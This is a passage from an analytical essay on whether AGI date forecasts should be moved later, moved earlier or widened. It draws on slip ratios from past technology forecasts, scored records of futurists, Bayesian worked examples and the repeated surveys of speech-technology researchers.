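Here r is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes. In their example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when similar books average 4,000. If r is 0.6, the corrected estimate is 8,800.

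Suppose, with invented numbers, that comparable AI milestones arrived an average of 30 years after the forecast was made, and a company head says AGI is four years away. Let r measure how well past forecasters could tell near milestones from distant ones. If r is 0.8, the corrected wait is about 9 years. If r is 0.3, it is about 22 years. The size of the correction therefore depends on r as well as on how late the milestones came.

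### Brooks on four speeds

Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, gives another reason why predicted dates are too early. New research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and change in the wider economy all move at different speeds, and he thinks many people see one moving fast and assume the others will keep up.

The history of neural networks shows how slow research can be. By 1960, researchers had developed the simple artificial neuron that today's systems still use. The main method for training networks of these neurons was in place by about 1982, but the networks took another 30 years to beat other approaches to computer vision. Hype can build faster. The key paper behind large language models appeared in June 2017, and by 2023 people generally accepted these models as the next big thing in AI.

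For deployment, Brooks cites SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. The total grew 38 percent a year, which he considers very high for a complex technology. At that rate, a product that started with 10,000 units would need about 14 years to reach a million. Brooks contrasts such rates with a claim by the head of one robot company that humanoid robots will be in 10 percent of American households by 2030.

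If a company head predicts AGI in a laboratory by 2030, a reader who expects offices to have changed by then should add years for deployment. The forecast could still be right, so Brooks's argument applies more to the reader than to the company head, unless the company head has also confused the speed of development with the speed of deployment.

Rodney Brooks's own record is better evidence that technology arrives later than forecast. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human space travel, which he believes many readers found very pessimistic. Eight years later he concluded that "overall I was a little too optimistic". He had worked in AI for 42 years by the time he made the predictions and had tried to allow for slow deployment, but he did not allow enough. However, this is one person's judgment of his own work, and not all his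 errors were too optimistic, since he did not foresee how quickly the number of Falcon 9 launches would grow.

### Early AI as the reference class

The closest reference class for AGI dates is probably the forecasts that the founders of AI made about their own field, since theses and railways have little in common with AGI.

The chess forecast of 1957 had a slip ratio of 4. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), the published version of the same lecture, also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem within ten years. When that came true depends on how much of the work the computer has to do and what counts as important. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem with a computer, but they designed the proof and the machine checked the cases. In 1996 a program written by William McCune proved the Robbins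 conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, though its importance is open to dispute. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The three dates give slip ratios of 1.9, 3.9 and 6.9.

Muehlhauser collected I. J. Good's successive forecasts. In 1959 Good's guess for a useful artificial brain centred on 1979. In 1962 he predicted that machines would take over the most difficult problems of science in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, around 1994, give or take ten years. The forecasts describe slightly different events, but his central date moved about 15 years later between 1959 and 1970. No machine has met his 1970 description yet, so even the later date was too early, and that forecast has a slip ratio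 of at least 56 ÷ 24, or 2.3.

Muehlhauser studied old AI forecasts in 2016 to find out whether their patterns should change today's forecasts. His findings support moving AGI dates later less strongly than the famous quotations do. He places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973 and finds that people commonly exaggerate even that period's hype. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that copied specialists' decisions in narrow fields, and he found only three published individual forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992. The history therefore looks more like one long episode of over-optimism about human-level AI than a repeated mistake.

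He also examined 65 individual forecasts. About 70 percent came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. He advises against drawing strong conclusions from such a narrow sample.

The optimists may not have been typical of their time. Most early AI papers gave no dates, and sceptics may have had less reason to write one down. When Marvin Minsky offered some optimistic bets at a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected human-level AI within 20 years, but 42 percent thought it was more than 50 years away, which meant after 2022. The correction to today's AGI dates would be large if it were based on the famous founders' forecasts, but much smaller if it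 were based on those of everyone in the survey. Today's company heads look more like the founders, since they lead the work and announce dates in public, but that similarity is a matter of judgment and can't be established from the data.

### Multiplying by the slip ratio

The simplest correction stretches the forecast by the usual slip ratio:

corrected wait = predicted lead time × slip ratio

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a company head predicts AGI by the end of 2030, a lead time of 4 years. Multiplying that lead time by a ratio of 2 gives 8 years, or the end of 2034, and a ratio of 4 gives 16 years, or the end of 2042. The table applies some of the ratios above to the same forecast.

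| Reference class | Slip ratio | Corrected wait | Corrected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail projects (average) | 1.28 | 5.1 years | early 2032 |
| Honours theses (average) | 1.6 | 6.5 years | mid-2033 |
| Good's 1970 forecast | at least 2.3 | at least 9.3 years | 2036 or later |
| Computer chess champion | 4 | 16 years | end of 2042 |
| Important new theorem, if it arrived in 2026 | 6.9 | 27.6 years | mid-2054 |

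Every row moves the date later, by anywhere from about one year to more than 23. The lower rows each rest on a single forecast that people remember partly because it was so far off. The UK government update treats fewer than 20 projects as too few for proper reference class forecasting. By that standard, the early AI forecasts are a reason to expect delay, but there are too few of them to give a reliable multiplier.

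Another way to adjust a forecast is to add the usual slip instead of multiplying by the usual ratio. The chess forecast slipped by 30 years, so this method would move AGI from 2030 to 2060, but it would also add 30 years to a forecast about next spring. Multiplying makes more sense if longer jobs run into longer delays. It also assumes that slip ratios stay roughly stable from one forecast to the next, which can be checked against repeated surveys of speech researchers.

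### Old corrections and new forecasters

A correction based on forecasts from the 1950s and 1960s may not fit forecasts from the 2020s. The early researchers made specific mistakes that their successors need not repeat. Some believed that a program able to play great chess would capture the core of human thought. In 1961 Minsky thought it possible, though unlikely, that an IBM 704 computer with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times faster than the 704. He also judges that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique of AI was largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. If a careful reader could have spotted the problems in 1965, examining the arguments behind today's AGI dates may work better than multiplying the predicted waits by a ratio from old forecasts.

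Defenders of the correction can answer that planners remain optimistic even when the details of their projects differ. Kahneman and Tversky recommended comparing projects by percentage overrun because it reflects how realistic planners are, a problem shared by planners in very different technologies. Flyvbjerg's finding of no improvement over 70 years also supports this answer. But his data come from railways, roads, bridges and tunnels, and he concedes that a reference class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies. Kahneman and Tversky listed the date of a cure for leukaemia among essentially unique problems, where experts have little to go on except the case itself, and the date of AGI may be another.

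Forecasters may also have corrected their dates already. According to Muehlhauser's sources, most AI researchers had begun to guard against over-optimism by the mid-1970s. The phrase "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel at which senior researchers warned their colleagues about inflated expectations. But Kahneman and Tversky doubted that people adjust their estimates enough, because the adjusted figure stays too close to the original. Good's revisions and the students' worst-case dates fit that pattern.

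Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a one-hour computer assignment due in one or two weeks. Students who simply made a prediction expected to finish in 5.5 days and took 6.8. A second group first recalled when they usually finished such work, but their predictions were still too optimistic. A third group also had to describe how they could end up finishing this assignment as close to the deadline as usual. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0.

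The optimism had disappeared, but the typical error was little changed, at about 1.9 days compared with 1.8 in the first group, because some students now guessed too late. If they had relied entirely on their memory of finishing about a day before a deadline, they would have been far too pessimistic. Other students who predicted the first group's finishing times guessed 8.5 days on average, which was 1.7 days too late. An outsider who pushes back a company head's date could also push it too far.

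Multiplying today's AGI forecasts by the slip ratio of earlier forecasts counts the same delay twice only if today's forecasters allow more for delay than the earlier ones did. The ratio is calculated from published dates, so it already reflects any allowance the earlier forecasters made. Suppose a company head privately expects AGI in two years but publicly says four because of the field's past delays. If the earlier forecasters made no such allowance and had a slip ratio of 4, the right multiplier for the public date is 2, which gives 2034 instead of 2042. Outsiders cannot see the private estimate, so the slip ratios of recent AI forecasts are a better guide to the multiplier than those of forecasts from 1957.

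## The case for moving AGI dates earlier

Forecasts that came true late are evidence of delay, but they also show that the predicted capabilities arrived. That matters to the many people who have doubted that anyone could build AGI. Simon and Newell were 30 years out on when a computer would become chess champion, but someone who said in 1957 that none ever would was wrong about whether it would happen. If enthusiasts keep turning out to be right about what is possible, a doubter should think AGI more likely to arrive, and so more likely to arrive by any given year.

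Suppose Clara thinks there is a 40 percent chance that AGI will ever arrive, and an even chance that it will come by 2080 if it does. Her overall chance of AGI by 2080 is then 20 percent. If the record of past forecasts persuades her to raise the 40 percent to 80, her chance for 2080 doubles to 40 percent, even though she expects the work to go no faster. The delays in that record give her little reason to move her dates later, because her dates already allow for them. Even the chess forecast's slip ratio would only push a company head's forecast of 2030 back to 2042, well before 2080.

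The idea that enthusiasts judge possibility better than doubters do is an old one. The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke made it a "law" in 1962. In the version given in SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke's Laws*, distinguished elderly scientists are almost certainly right when they call something possible and very probably wrong when they call it impossible. *Futurism's Track Record*, an essay based on reading many old predictions, concludes that educated opinion almost always greatly underestimates what will become feasible, while futurists judge feasibility far better but often expect things too soon. These are one reader's impressions, and no systematic survey backs them. The essay also finds that futurists have little ability to predict a technology's long-term social effects, so a good record on capabilities would not extend to claims about what AGI will do to society.

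### Doubters who changed their minds

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews went to a conference on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to give money and choose careers. He associated the movement with mosquito nets and better conditions for hens, but most of the people he met wanted to talk about the dangers of AI. He then wrote on the news site Vox that he feared a technology that did not exist was distracting the movement from people and animals it could help. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) calls it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong.

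He had assumed that if AI were going to matter so much, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He now thinks that such institutions are worse at prediction than he believed, or have little reason to try. He had also distrusted any argument that required several leaps of imagination. He considered self-driving cars a reasonable subject because companies were already testing them, but he did not think the same of a machine that could outsmart people.

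Matthews now trusts the people who were already expecting transformative AI over a decade ago "much, much more". He concedes that this is a blunt rule, that these people disagree about a great deal, and that the same style of speculation worked badly for the Extropians, a group of futurists active in the 1990s. His own view has changed less than this suggests. He is extremely sceptical that AI will make the economy grow by 30 percent a year, whereas in 2015 he would have dismissed the idea outright.

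Matthews's concession about the Extropians matters because the two groups overlap. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who spoke at the 2015 conference, had been a prominent Extropian, so the community's record looks better or worse depending on when one starts counting. Matthews's examples also include little evidence of forecasts coming true late. Two forecasters he praises, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, mostly erred by greatly underestimating how much AI companies would earn in 2025. His story is good evidence that a doubter can be badly wrong about direction, but it does not show how to treat forecasters whose dates keep slipping.

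The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a different mistake. In 2009 he said he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but that for all he knew it might take thousands of years. In *On being wrong about AI*, he says he thought he was being radically uncertain. In practice he had asked for proof only from people who predicted dramatic change, and had let everyone else assume things would stay much the same.

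In 2009 he described his uncertainty as "in the exponent". Taken literally, that gives AGI a substantial chance of arriving this century. Someone who considers waits of 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and 1,000 to 10,000 years equally likely gives AGI a one-in-three chance of arriving in the next hundred years. A person who claims to have no idea when AGI will come, but plans as if it will not come this century, can therefore shift to a much earlier forecast just by taking that claim seriously.

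In *AI Bet!*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2023) estimated that at least 95 percent of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. ChatGPT had just earned a D on his labour economics midterm, and he bet $500 that no AI would get an A on at least five of six of his exams by January 2029. Three months later GPT-4 took the same midterm and scored 73 out of 100, an A and the equivalent of the fourth-best mark in the class. Caplan wrote, in a post quoted in Aaronson's *On overexcitable children*, "AI enthusiasts have cried wolf for decades. GPT-4 is the wolf." In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, he wrote that "Base rates have clearly failed me" and that he would have expected a C that year and a B in three years.

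Caplan's 95 percent base rate may have misled him because it groups technologies that arrive late with those that never work. Such a rate is a fair guide to whether a product will meet its launch date, but it makes eventual arrival look far too unlikely.

### Karnofsky on past futurists

Changes of mind like these could still be reactions to one surprising success. A better test would check how often people who made many predictions were right. Holden Karnofsky reports such a test in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this century the most important in human history, and people often replied that nobody can predict so far ahead. He asked the firm Arb Research to score old predictions from the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Robert Heinlein and Clarke. He chose these writers because they were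 famous for entertaining stories, so their fame was unlikely to rest on a few lucky forecasts.

Asimov and Clarke got a little under half of their long-range predictions right and Heinlein about a third, which Karnofsky considers fine for novelists who gave little reasoning and no probabilities. He expects forecasters of advanced AI to do better, since they have surveyed hundreds of researchers, written long reports and trained themselves to state probabilities. But he thinks the prospect of advanced AI is worth taking seriously even if their forecasts are only as good as Asimov's, with about an even chance of being right on hard questions. Critics tend to merge two complaints about past forecasters. Karnofsky agrees that they were overconfident, but not that they were unable to make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right.

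This argument is about how much attention AI forecasts deserve, and it does not favour a particular date. With nothing else to go on, a hit rate of one half should also lead someone who gave AGI a 5 percent chance to raise that estimate and someone who gave it 95 percent to lower theirs.

Science fiction writers may also be the wrong comparison for people who run AI companies. The programmer Dan Luu graded a different set of futurists and found their records poor, but he thought much better of people who knew their subject in depth. These included Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives, who predicted in internal memos in the 1990s that the web browser would become a platform more important than any operating system. The memos gave few dates, so they are evidence of good judgment about direction but not about timing. Even that evidence is weak, because Luu picked these people from memory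 after they had succeeded. He also points out that Steve Ballmer, who had information as good as his predecessors had, said the iPhone had "no chance" of gaining a significant market share.

### Good judges and poor judges

A simplified calculation shows how much a track record could change a doubter's mind. Suppose 90 percent of the capabilities AI company leaders name arrive if the leaders are good judges of direction, and 30 percent if they are poor judges. A doubter who initially thinks these equally likely would give the next named capability a 60 percent chance of arriving.

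The doubter then learns that the leaders named five capabilities in the past and that four of them arrived. The chance of exactly four arrivals out of five is:

if they are good judges: 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.328

if they are poor judges: 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 = 0.028

The 5 appears because any one of the five could be the failure. Good judges are about 11.6 times as likely as poor ones to produce this record, so even odds become 11.6 to 1, and the doubter's belief that the leaders are good judges rises from 50 to about 92 percent. The chance that the next capability arrives is now:

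0.92 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.3 = 0.85

The doubter's estimate rose from 60 to 85 percent without using any dates, so it would be the same even if all four capabilities had arrived years late.

The conclusion reverses if the doubter counts three arrivals out of five instead of four, because the odds then favour poor judges by about 1.8 to 1. A critic could bring this about by persuading the doubter that one of the four has not really arrived, perhaps because the arrival criterion was vague.

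### When the record proves less

The calculation assumes that someone chose the five capabilities before knowing which would arrive. Suppose instead that a leader made 20 predictions, and an admirer later picked four successes and one failure from them. A poor judge's predictions would include enough of each to make such a list 89 percent of the time, and a good judge's would 88 percent of the time, so the list would be almost no evidence of good judgment. Luu describes futurists who similarly make hundreds of predictions and count only those that came true. The only protection is to score complete lists of old forecasts.

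"Eventually" also needs a time limit. Given several centuries, perhaps 95 percent of what good judges name would arrive, but so would 80 percent of what poor judges name. A record of four out of five would then be twice as likely to come from a poor judge as from a good one. Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, notes that futurists can count a prediction as a success even if it took "two to twenty times longer than I expected". For a company head who says at the end of 2026 that AGI will come by the end of 2030, twenty times longer means 2106. A record scored that generously gives a doubter no evidence about this century. The doubter has to set a limit, such as a slip ratio of 4, before scoring the record.

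If everyone expected a capability, its arrival does not distinguish good forecasters from poor ones. Arb's scorers tried to measure how obvious each prediction was by rating it from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend behind it). In 1964, for example, Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use phone screens to read documents and books as well as to see callers, which Karnofsky thinks would have been an impressive prediction even in 2004. The AI boom was not obvious either. Aaronson says the progress of neural networks after 2012 surprised almost everyone, including most AI experts.

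But Aaronson also points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued with him in 2009 that AI could come much sooner, did not expect larger neural networks to produce it. Yudkowsky seems to have expected someone to discover a revolutionary key to intelligence. A forecaster who predicts the right capability for the wrong reason may have been lucky, in which case the success is no reason to trust their next forecast. Peter Norvig, replying to Aaronson, says he is torn in the same way about the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Some of Kurzweil's predictions seem to Norvig to rest on little more than the assumption that exponential growth will continue, but many turned out better than Norvig's own, and over time he has leaned towards trusting Kurzweil.

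The calculation also treats the five capabilities as separate tests. But if speech recognition, translation, image recognition and essay writing all arrived because larger neural networks worked, they are closer to one success than to four. In the extreme case, the record shrinks to one success and one failure, which favours poor judges over good ones by more than 2 to 1. Someone who thinks AGI will come from the same methods can still treat those arrivals as progress towards it, but that is an argument about the technology, not the forecasters' judgment.

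### People who already expected AGI

The record changes people's views by different amounts, depending on how much they doubted beforehand. The table shows the change for people with different starting beliefs, given the same four arrivals out of five.

| Starting belief that leaders are good judges | Chance next capability arrives, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 64% |
| 50% | 60% | 85% |
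| 90% | 84% | 89% |
| 99% | 89% | 90% |

The strongest doubter gains 28 percentage points, while the firmest believer gains less than one. The gain is also small for someone who is sure of AGI for reasons unrelated to company leaders, such as the fact that human brains exist and obey the laws of physics. If Clara had started at 99 percent instead of 40, the record could raise her chance of AGI by 2080 from 49.5 percent to at most 50.

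In the past, more people had yet to be persuaded that AGI was feasible. *Futurism's Track Record* estimates that in 1955 very few leading thinkers besides Alan Turing, John von Neumann and I. J. Good thought it was, and that the proportion grew a great deal by 1980 and has grown further since. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023, whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, had less of this doubt left to overcome.

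Anna, who took the company head's date at face value, had none, so the record can only move her date later.

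## The case for widening the range and leaving its centre alone

Anna and Ben both took the record of forecasts that came true late as a reason to move a date, but it may not be possible to tell from that record which way to move it. New technologies often have to wait for something outside their inventors' control, such as a cheaper screen or a faster network, and people may not find out what was missing until it arrives. In that case, past errors show how far off the next forecast could be, but not whether it will be too early or too late. A gardener who has seen the last frost fall anywhere between late March and mid-May has no reason to expect a late one next year, but she keeps the covers out until mid-May in case. Similarly, someone who hears a company head's AGI date could keep it as the centre and put a wider range around it.

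### Right about what, wrong about when

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Timing Technology*, bases this argument on *The Media Lab* (1988), Stewart Brand's book about the MIT Media Lab, a research centre for new kinds of computing. Brand visited the lab in the 1980s and described its projects and what its members expected. Reading the book three decades later, Gwern found those expectations "remarkably accurate" about what would arrive, including pocket-sized computers. But few of the people in the book became rich, because their timing was usually some years off and somebody else succeeded.

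Gwern's explanation is that people keep trying a good idea too soon, until one of them happens to try it just after the last bottleneck has gone. The right moment becomes clear only after it has passed. Asking researchers doesn't help much, since few will say that their own field should wait 20 years, and they may also misjudge what is missing. In 1970 the AI researcher Donald Michie reported that most of his colleagues expected AGI in 10 to 100 years and broadly agreed that hardware was not the main obstacle. Gwern estimates that the hardware of the time fell short by a factor of at least a million.

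The videophone is one of Gwern's examples. In 1970 AT&T launched an improved Picturephone for homes and offices. Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* reports that company officials predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975 and a million by 1980. Pittsburgh had 33 sets a year after the launch there. Each set needed three pairs of wires and an amplifier every mile. NYU Poly Archives' *The Picturephone Mod II* quotes AT&T's forecast for 1980 as "perhaps one million sets", so the company hedged that figure.

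Video calls became common with cheap internet connections and camera phones, neither of which existed in 1970. Before then, people cited the videophone as proof that engineers misunderstand customers, who supposedly did not want to put on makeup to answer a call. In 2012, Gwern watched an aunt use an iPhone to video chat with her daughter half a continent away, and concluded that the early videophones hadn't been good enough. If arrival means a million users, the slip ratio is at most 42 ÷ 10 = 4.2.

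Forecasts about smartphones missed by less. Symbian's founder started writing the code for its phone operating system in 1994 and expected the system to be affordable by 2001. In The Register's *Symbian founder on mobile past, present and future* (2004), he said that even 2001 had been "a couple of years too early", which makes the slip ratio about 1.3. In August 2004 a market research firm put the smartphone's "big breakout period" 12 to 18 months away, according to LinuxDevices' *Smartphone boom coming soon* (2004). If the breakout came with the iPhone in mid-2007, it took nearly twice as long as the firm's upper estimate of 18 months.

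Money could not remove the bottlenecks immediately. European phone companies spent €110 billion on radio spectrum for third-generation (3G) networks in a few months in 2000, as Evans recalls in *Mobile, smartphones and hindsight*. But the first 3G phones that weren't "bricks" didn't reach the European market until 2005, and data services didn't get going until 2007.

These forecasts missed by very different amounts, but they all came true late, which counts against the claim that the direction of the next error is unknown. Virtual reality is some evidence that forecasts can also err the other way. After decades of failed headsets, many people had given up on the idea. Palmer Luckey, whose company Oculus revived it, says that someone could have built his headset in 2007 for a few thousand dollars, but nobody was paying attention. Anyone who expected more delay because of the earlier failures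 would have been wrong by then. However, Luckey was describing his own success, and Gwern chose these cases with hindsight instead of scoring a complete list.

John McCarthy's forecast of "five to 500 years" is an extreme example of the same attitude. Muehlhauser traces the phrase to a 1977 article in which McCarthy said that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, or "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. Counted from 1977, his range runs from 1982 to 2477. If the error is a factor of ten either way, the centre is 50 years, or 2027. That looks like a good guess today, but McCarthy never named it, and the full range was too wide to plan around.

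### A factor of two either way

Suppose again that at the end of 2026 a company head predicts AGI by the end of 2030, a lead time of 4 years. If such forecasts are typically off by a factor of two in either direction, the wait could be as short as 2 years or as long as 8. The range runs from the end of 2028 to the end of 2034, and the centre stays at 2030. I. J. Good gave his 1959 guess in the same form, but his factor of one and a half turned out to be too small.

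The range extends two years on the early side and four on the late side, because halving a wait saves less time than doubling it adds. This also makes the mean longer than the median. *Why software projects take longer than you think* (Bernhardsson, 2019) gives the example of a one-week job that is equally likely to take half a week, one week or two weeks. For the AGI forecast, the equally likely waits would be 2, 4 and 8 years, so the median would still be 4 years but the mean would be about 4.7.

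Bernhardsson's fuller model is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve:

mean wait = median wait × e^(σ²/2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the wait. If about two-thirds of outcomes fall within a factor of two of the median, σ is the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69, and a median wait of 4 years gives a mean wait of 4 × 1.27 = 5.1 years. The table applies the same formula to other error factors.

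| Typical error, either way | Middle two-thirds of waits | Median | Mean | Chance of a wait under 1 year | Chance of a wait over 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 | 2.7 to 6 years | 4 years | 4.3 years | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Factor of 2 | 2 to 8 years | 4 years | 5.1 years | 2% | 2% |
| Factor of 4 | 1 to 16 years | 4 years | 10.5 years | 16% | 16% |

With a typical error of a factor of four, the mean wait is more than twice the median. The chance of AGI by the end of 2027 rises to 16 percent, from close to zero with a factor of 1.5.

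The gap between the median and mean slip ratios weakens part of the case for moving dates later. In a set of software projects that Bernhardsson found, projects took 1.81 times as long as estimated on average, but the median project took exactly as long as estimated. Multiplying each estimate by 1.81 would have made most of those forecasts too late. The British government's IT projects had the same pattern. An average slip ratio above 1 can therefore come from a few very late projects, with no general tendency to be late. Most of the psychology students, however, finished their theses late.

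A curve that Bernhardsson fitted to data from a single source has an infinite mean, which he loosely interprets as a sign that some tasks are essentially impossible. An AGI forecast that gives "never" some probability also has no finite mean date, so the median is the more useful centre.

### How wide the range should be

A typical error of a factor of two is only an assumption until someone measures it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured errors for the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They pretended to stand at each past date, extended the trend of the latest few years and compared the result with what happened, which gave them 8,212 forecasts. In their basic model, the average squared error grows in proportion to

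τ + τ²/m

where τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from random shocks that accumulate, and the second from misjudging the trend itself. With m = 5, the sum is 10 for a five-year forecast and 100 for a twenty-year forecast, so the typical error is about 3.2 times as large (the square root of 10).

If a cost falls at a steady rate, an error in the cost becomes a proportional error in the date when the technology gets cheap enough to use. A range for a twenty-year forecast should then be about three times as wide, in years, as one for a five-year forecast. A constant error factor would make it four times as wide, which is fairly close. Farmer and Lafond had long price records to work with, but AGI has none, so the width of its range has to come from rougher evidence.

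One such source is disagreement among experts. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that so many informed people disagree about AI dates that giving a narrow range means assuming almost none of them see things more clearly than you do. Ord's median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, and his 80 percent range is 3 to 100 years, or from about a quarter of the median wait to about eight times it. Even so, he told Wiblin in an interview that he could not rule out arrival within nine months.

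Many people known for forecasting early dates also give wide ranges. Ord cites the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose median was 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His 80 percent range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks "4 years" is a poor summary of this, because most listeners would take it to mean "between 3 and 5". Expert disagreement supports a wide range, but it gives no reason to centre that range on a company head's date.

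### Halstead's ten points

Kokotajlo belongs to the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress with a computer model. In August 2026 the group published new dates for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. With member Brendan Halstead's settings, the model gave a 70 percent chance of one by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 percent.

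Halstead's revision looks like widening, but it could equally be a shift to later dates. It moved about ten percentage points of probability from before 2030 to after 2035 and left about 20 percent between those dates. Pure widening would have kept the median where it was and made very early dates more likely. Both published figures are for dates after the median, so we can't tell from them whether that happened.

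If we fit a lognormal curve to each pair of figures, the median moves from about mid-2028 to late 2028, and the typical error grows from a factor of about 3.3 to 4.6. This rough estimate suggests that Halstead both widened the range and moved its centre later, which fits his stated reasons. He called the model overconfident and also wrote that unknown unknowns "should shift the median later".

His colleagues used the same model but made different adjustments. Eli Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for mistakes in the model. He had done the same with an earlier version, which gave a median of December 2028 for a similar milestone, and he now thinks his adjusted forecast of 2030 looks closer to correct. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because three ways of extrapolating progress gave similar dates. He also moved his forecast a month earlier after comparing recent progress with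 the group's scenario *AI 2027*.

Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks if the methods make the same mistakes. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares two rules for forecasting costs, one in which costs fall steadily with time and one in which they fall with the total number of units produced. In the vast majority of cases, both rules missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. The AI Futures Project concedes that its members may have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views.

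Forecast ranges also tend to widen as their centres move later. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect to become less sure of the date if AGI starts to look further away, because computing power and research staff are likely to grow more slowly later on, which spreads the remaining probability over more years.

### If nearly all the errors are late

Critics can object that an error that keeps recurring in the same direction is not noise. Farmer and Lafond mention that experts' forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. Tripling each forecast would have made it about right, while widening it by a factor of three in both directions would have meant continuing to prepare for costs at a third of the forecast.

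The same can happen with dates. Suppose three past forecasts had slip ratios of 1, 2 and 4. Their typical ratio (the geometric mean) is 2, and the other two are within a factor of two of it. For a lead time of 4 years, this gives a centre of 8 years and a range of 4 to 16. Someone who treats the whole record as noise keeps the centre at 4 years and needs a factor of four to cover the worst case, which gives a range of 1 to 16. They put half the probability before the end of 2030, although none of the three forecasts came true early.

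One reply is that the late errors may not be independent evidence. If early and late were equally likely, ten independent forecasts would all be late only once in 1,024 tries. But if all ten depended on cheaper computing power, they are closer to a single forecast, which would be late half the time. This reply also weakens the case for widening the range, because ten errors with one cause are poor evidence of how large the next error will be.

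Another reply is that technologies arrive later than forecast less often than famous failures suggest. Surveyed speech researchers erred in both directions, and AI did well on Bryan Caplan's exam sooner than he expected. But Caplan was a sceptic, so his error is weak evidence about whether the dates given by enthusiasts, such as the company heads, are too early.

The best test is therefore the median slip ratio in a complete list of forecasts by people in a similar position. If the median is close to 1, the company head's date can stay at the centre of a wider range. If it is close to 2, the centre has to move to 2034, however wide the range is.

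## Is lateness regular enough to correct for? Speech technology surveys, 1997 to 2021

Multiplying a new forecast by an old slip ratio works only if forecasts in the field keep running late by about the same proportion. This is hard to check because forecasters rarely answer the same question twice. Speech technology is an exception because its researchers have predicted dates for the same list of developments five times.

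### The same questions every six years

*Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) gives the results of all five surveys. Every six years from 1997 to 2021, people at the same speech recognition workshop received a list of statements, such as "TV closed captioning is automatic and pervasive". For each statement, they gave the year they expected it to come true or thought it already had, or answered "never". The list grew from 12 statements to 30, but the original 12 kept their wording. The table covers those 12.

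| Survey | Respondents | Median date | Years ahead | "Never" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2010 | 13 | 17% |
| 2003 | 105 | 2020 | 17 | 22% |
| 2009 | 127 | 2028 | 19 | 28% |
| 2015 | 61 | 2025 | 10 | 17% |
| 2021 | 21 | 2030 | 9 | 2% |

The 1997 answers were so pessimistic that the workshop participants agreed not to publish them, for fear of how funding agencies might react. They appeared only in 2005, together with the 2003 results. A field's public forecasts can therefore be more optimistic than its members' anonymous answers, and most old forecasts that people quote today were public.

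In the six years between the 1997 and 2003 surveys, the expected dates moved about six years into the future, so the developments seemed no closer. The size of the shift depends on the measure. The median date moved by ten years. Moore (2005), in *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003*, reports that the most common answers were about ten years ahead both times, so they moved by roughly five or six years. The mean barely changed, from 2056 to 2055, but a few very distant dates, including the year 10,000, distort it.

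One respondent in 1997 answered every statement with "in 10 years" and added that this answer had been valid 25 years earlier and would stay valid for the next 25. If the predicted date moves a year later every year, the capability never arrives, and no multiplier can correct the forecast.

### The low point in 2009

Pessimism peaked in 2009, when the median predicted date was 19 years away and more than a quarter of the answers were "never". Moore (2011) concluded in *Progress and prospects for speech technology* that the future seemed "generally no nearer" than it had been in the past. Respondents' optimism did not correlate with their years in the field.

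In August 2011 Microsoft announced a breakthrough with deep (many-layered) neural networks. On a standard set of recorded telephone conversations, its system got 18.5 percent of the words wrong, a third fewer than older methods, according to the timeline in Moore's *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*. Apple released its voice assistant Siri two months later.

Few respondents had expected this. In 2009, 29 percent thought that most speech recognisers would never stop using hidden Markov models, the statistical method that had dominated the field for decades. The median forecast for when they would stop was 2033 in that survey and 2025 in the 2015 survey. In 2021 nobody answered "never".

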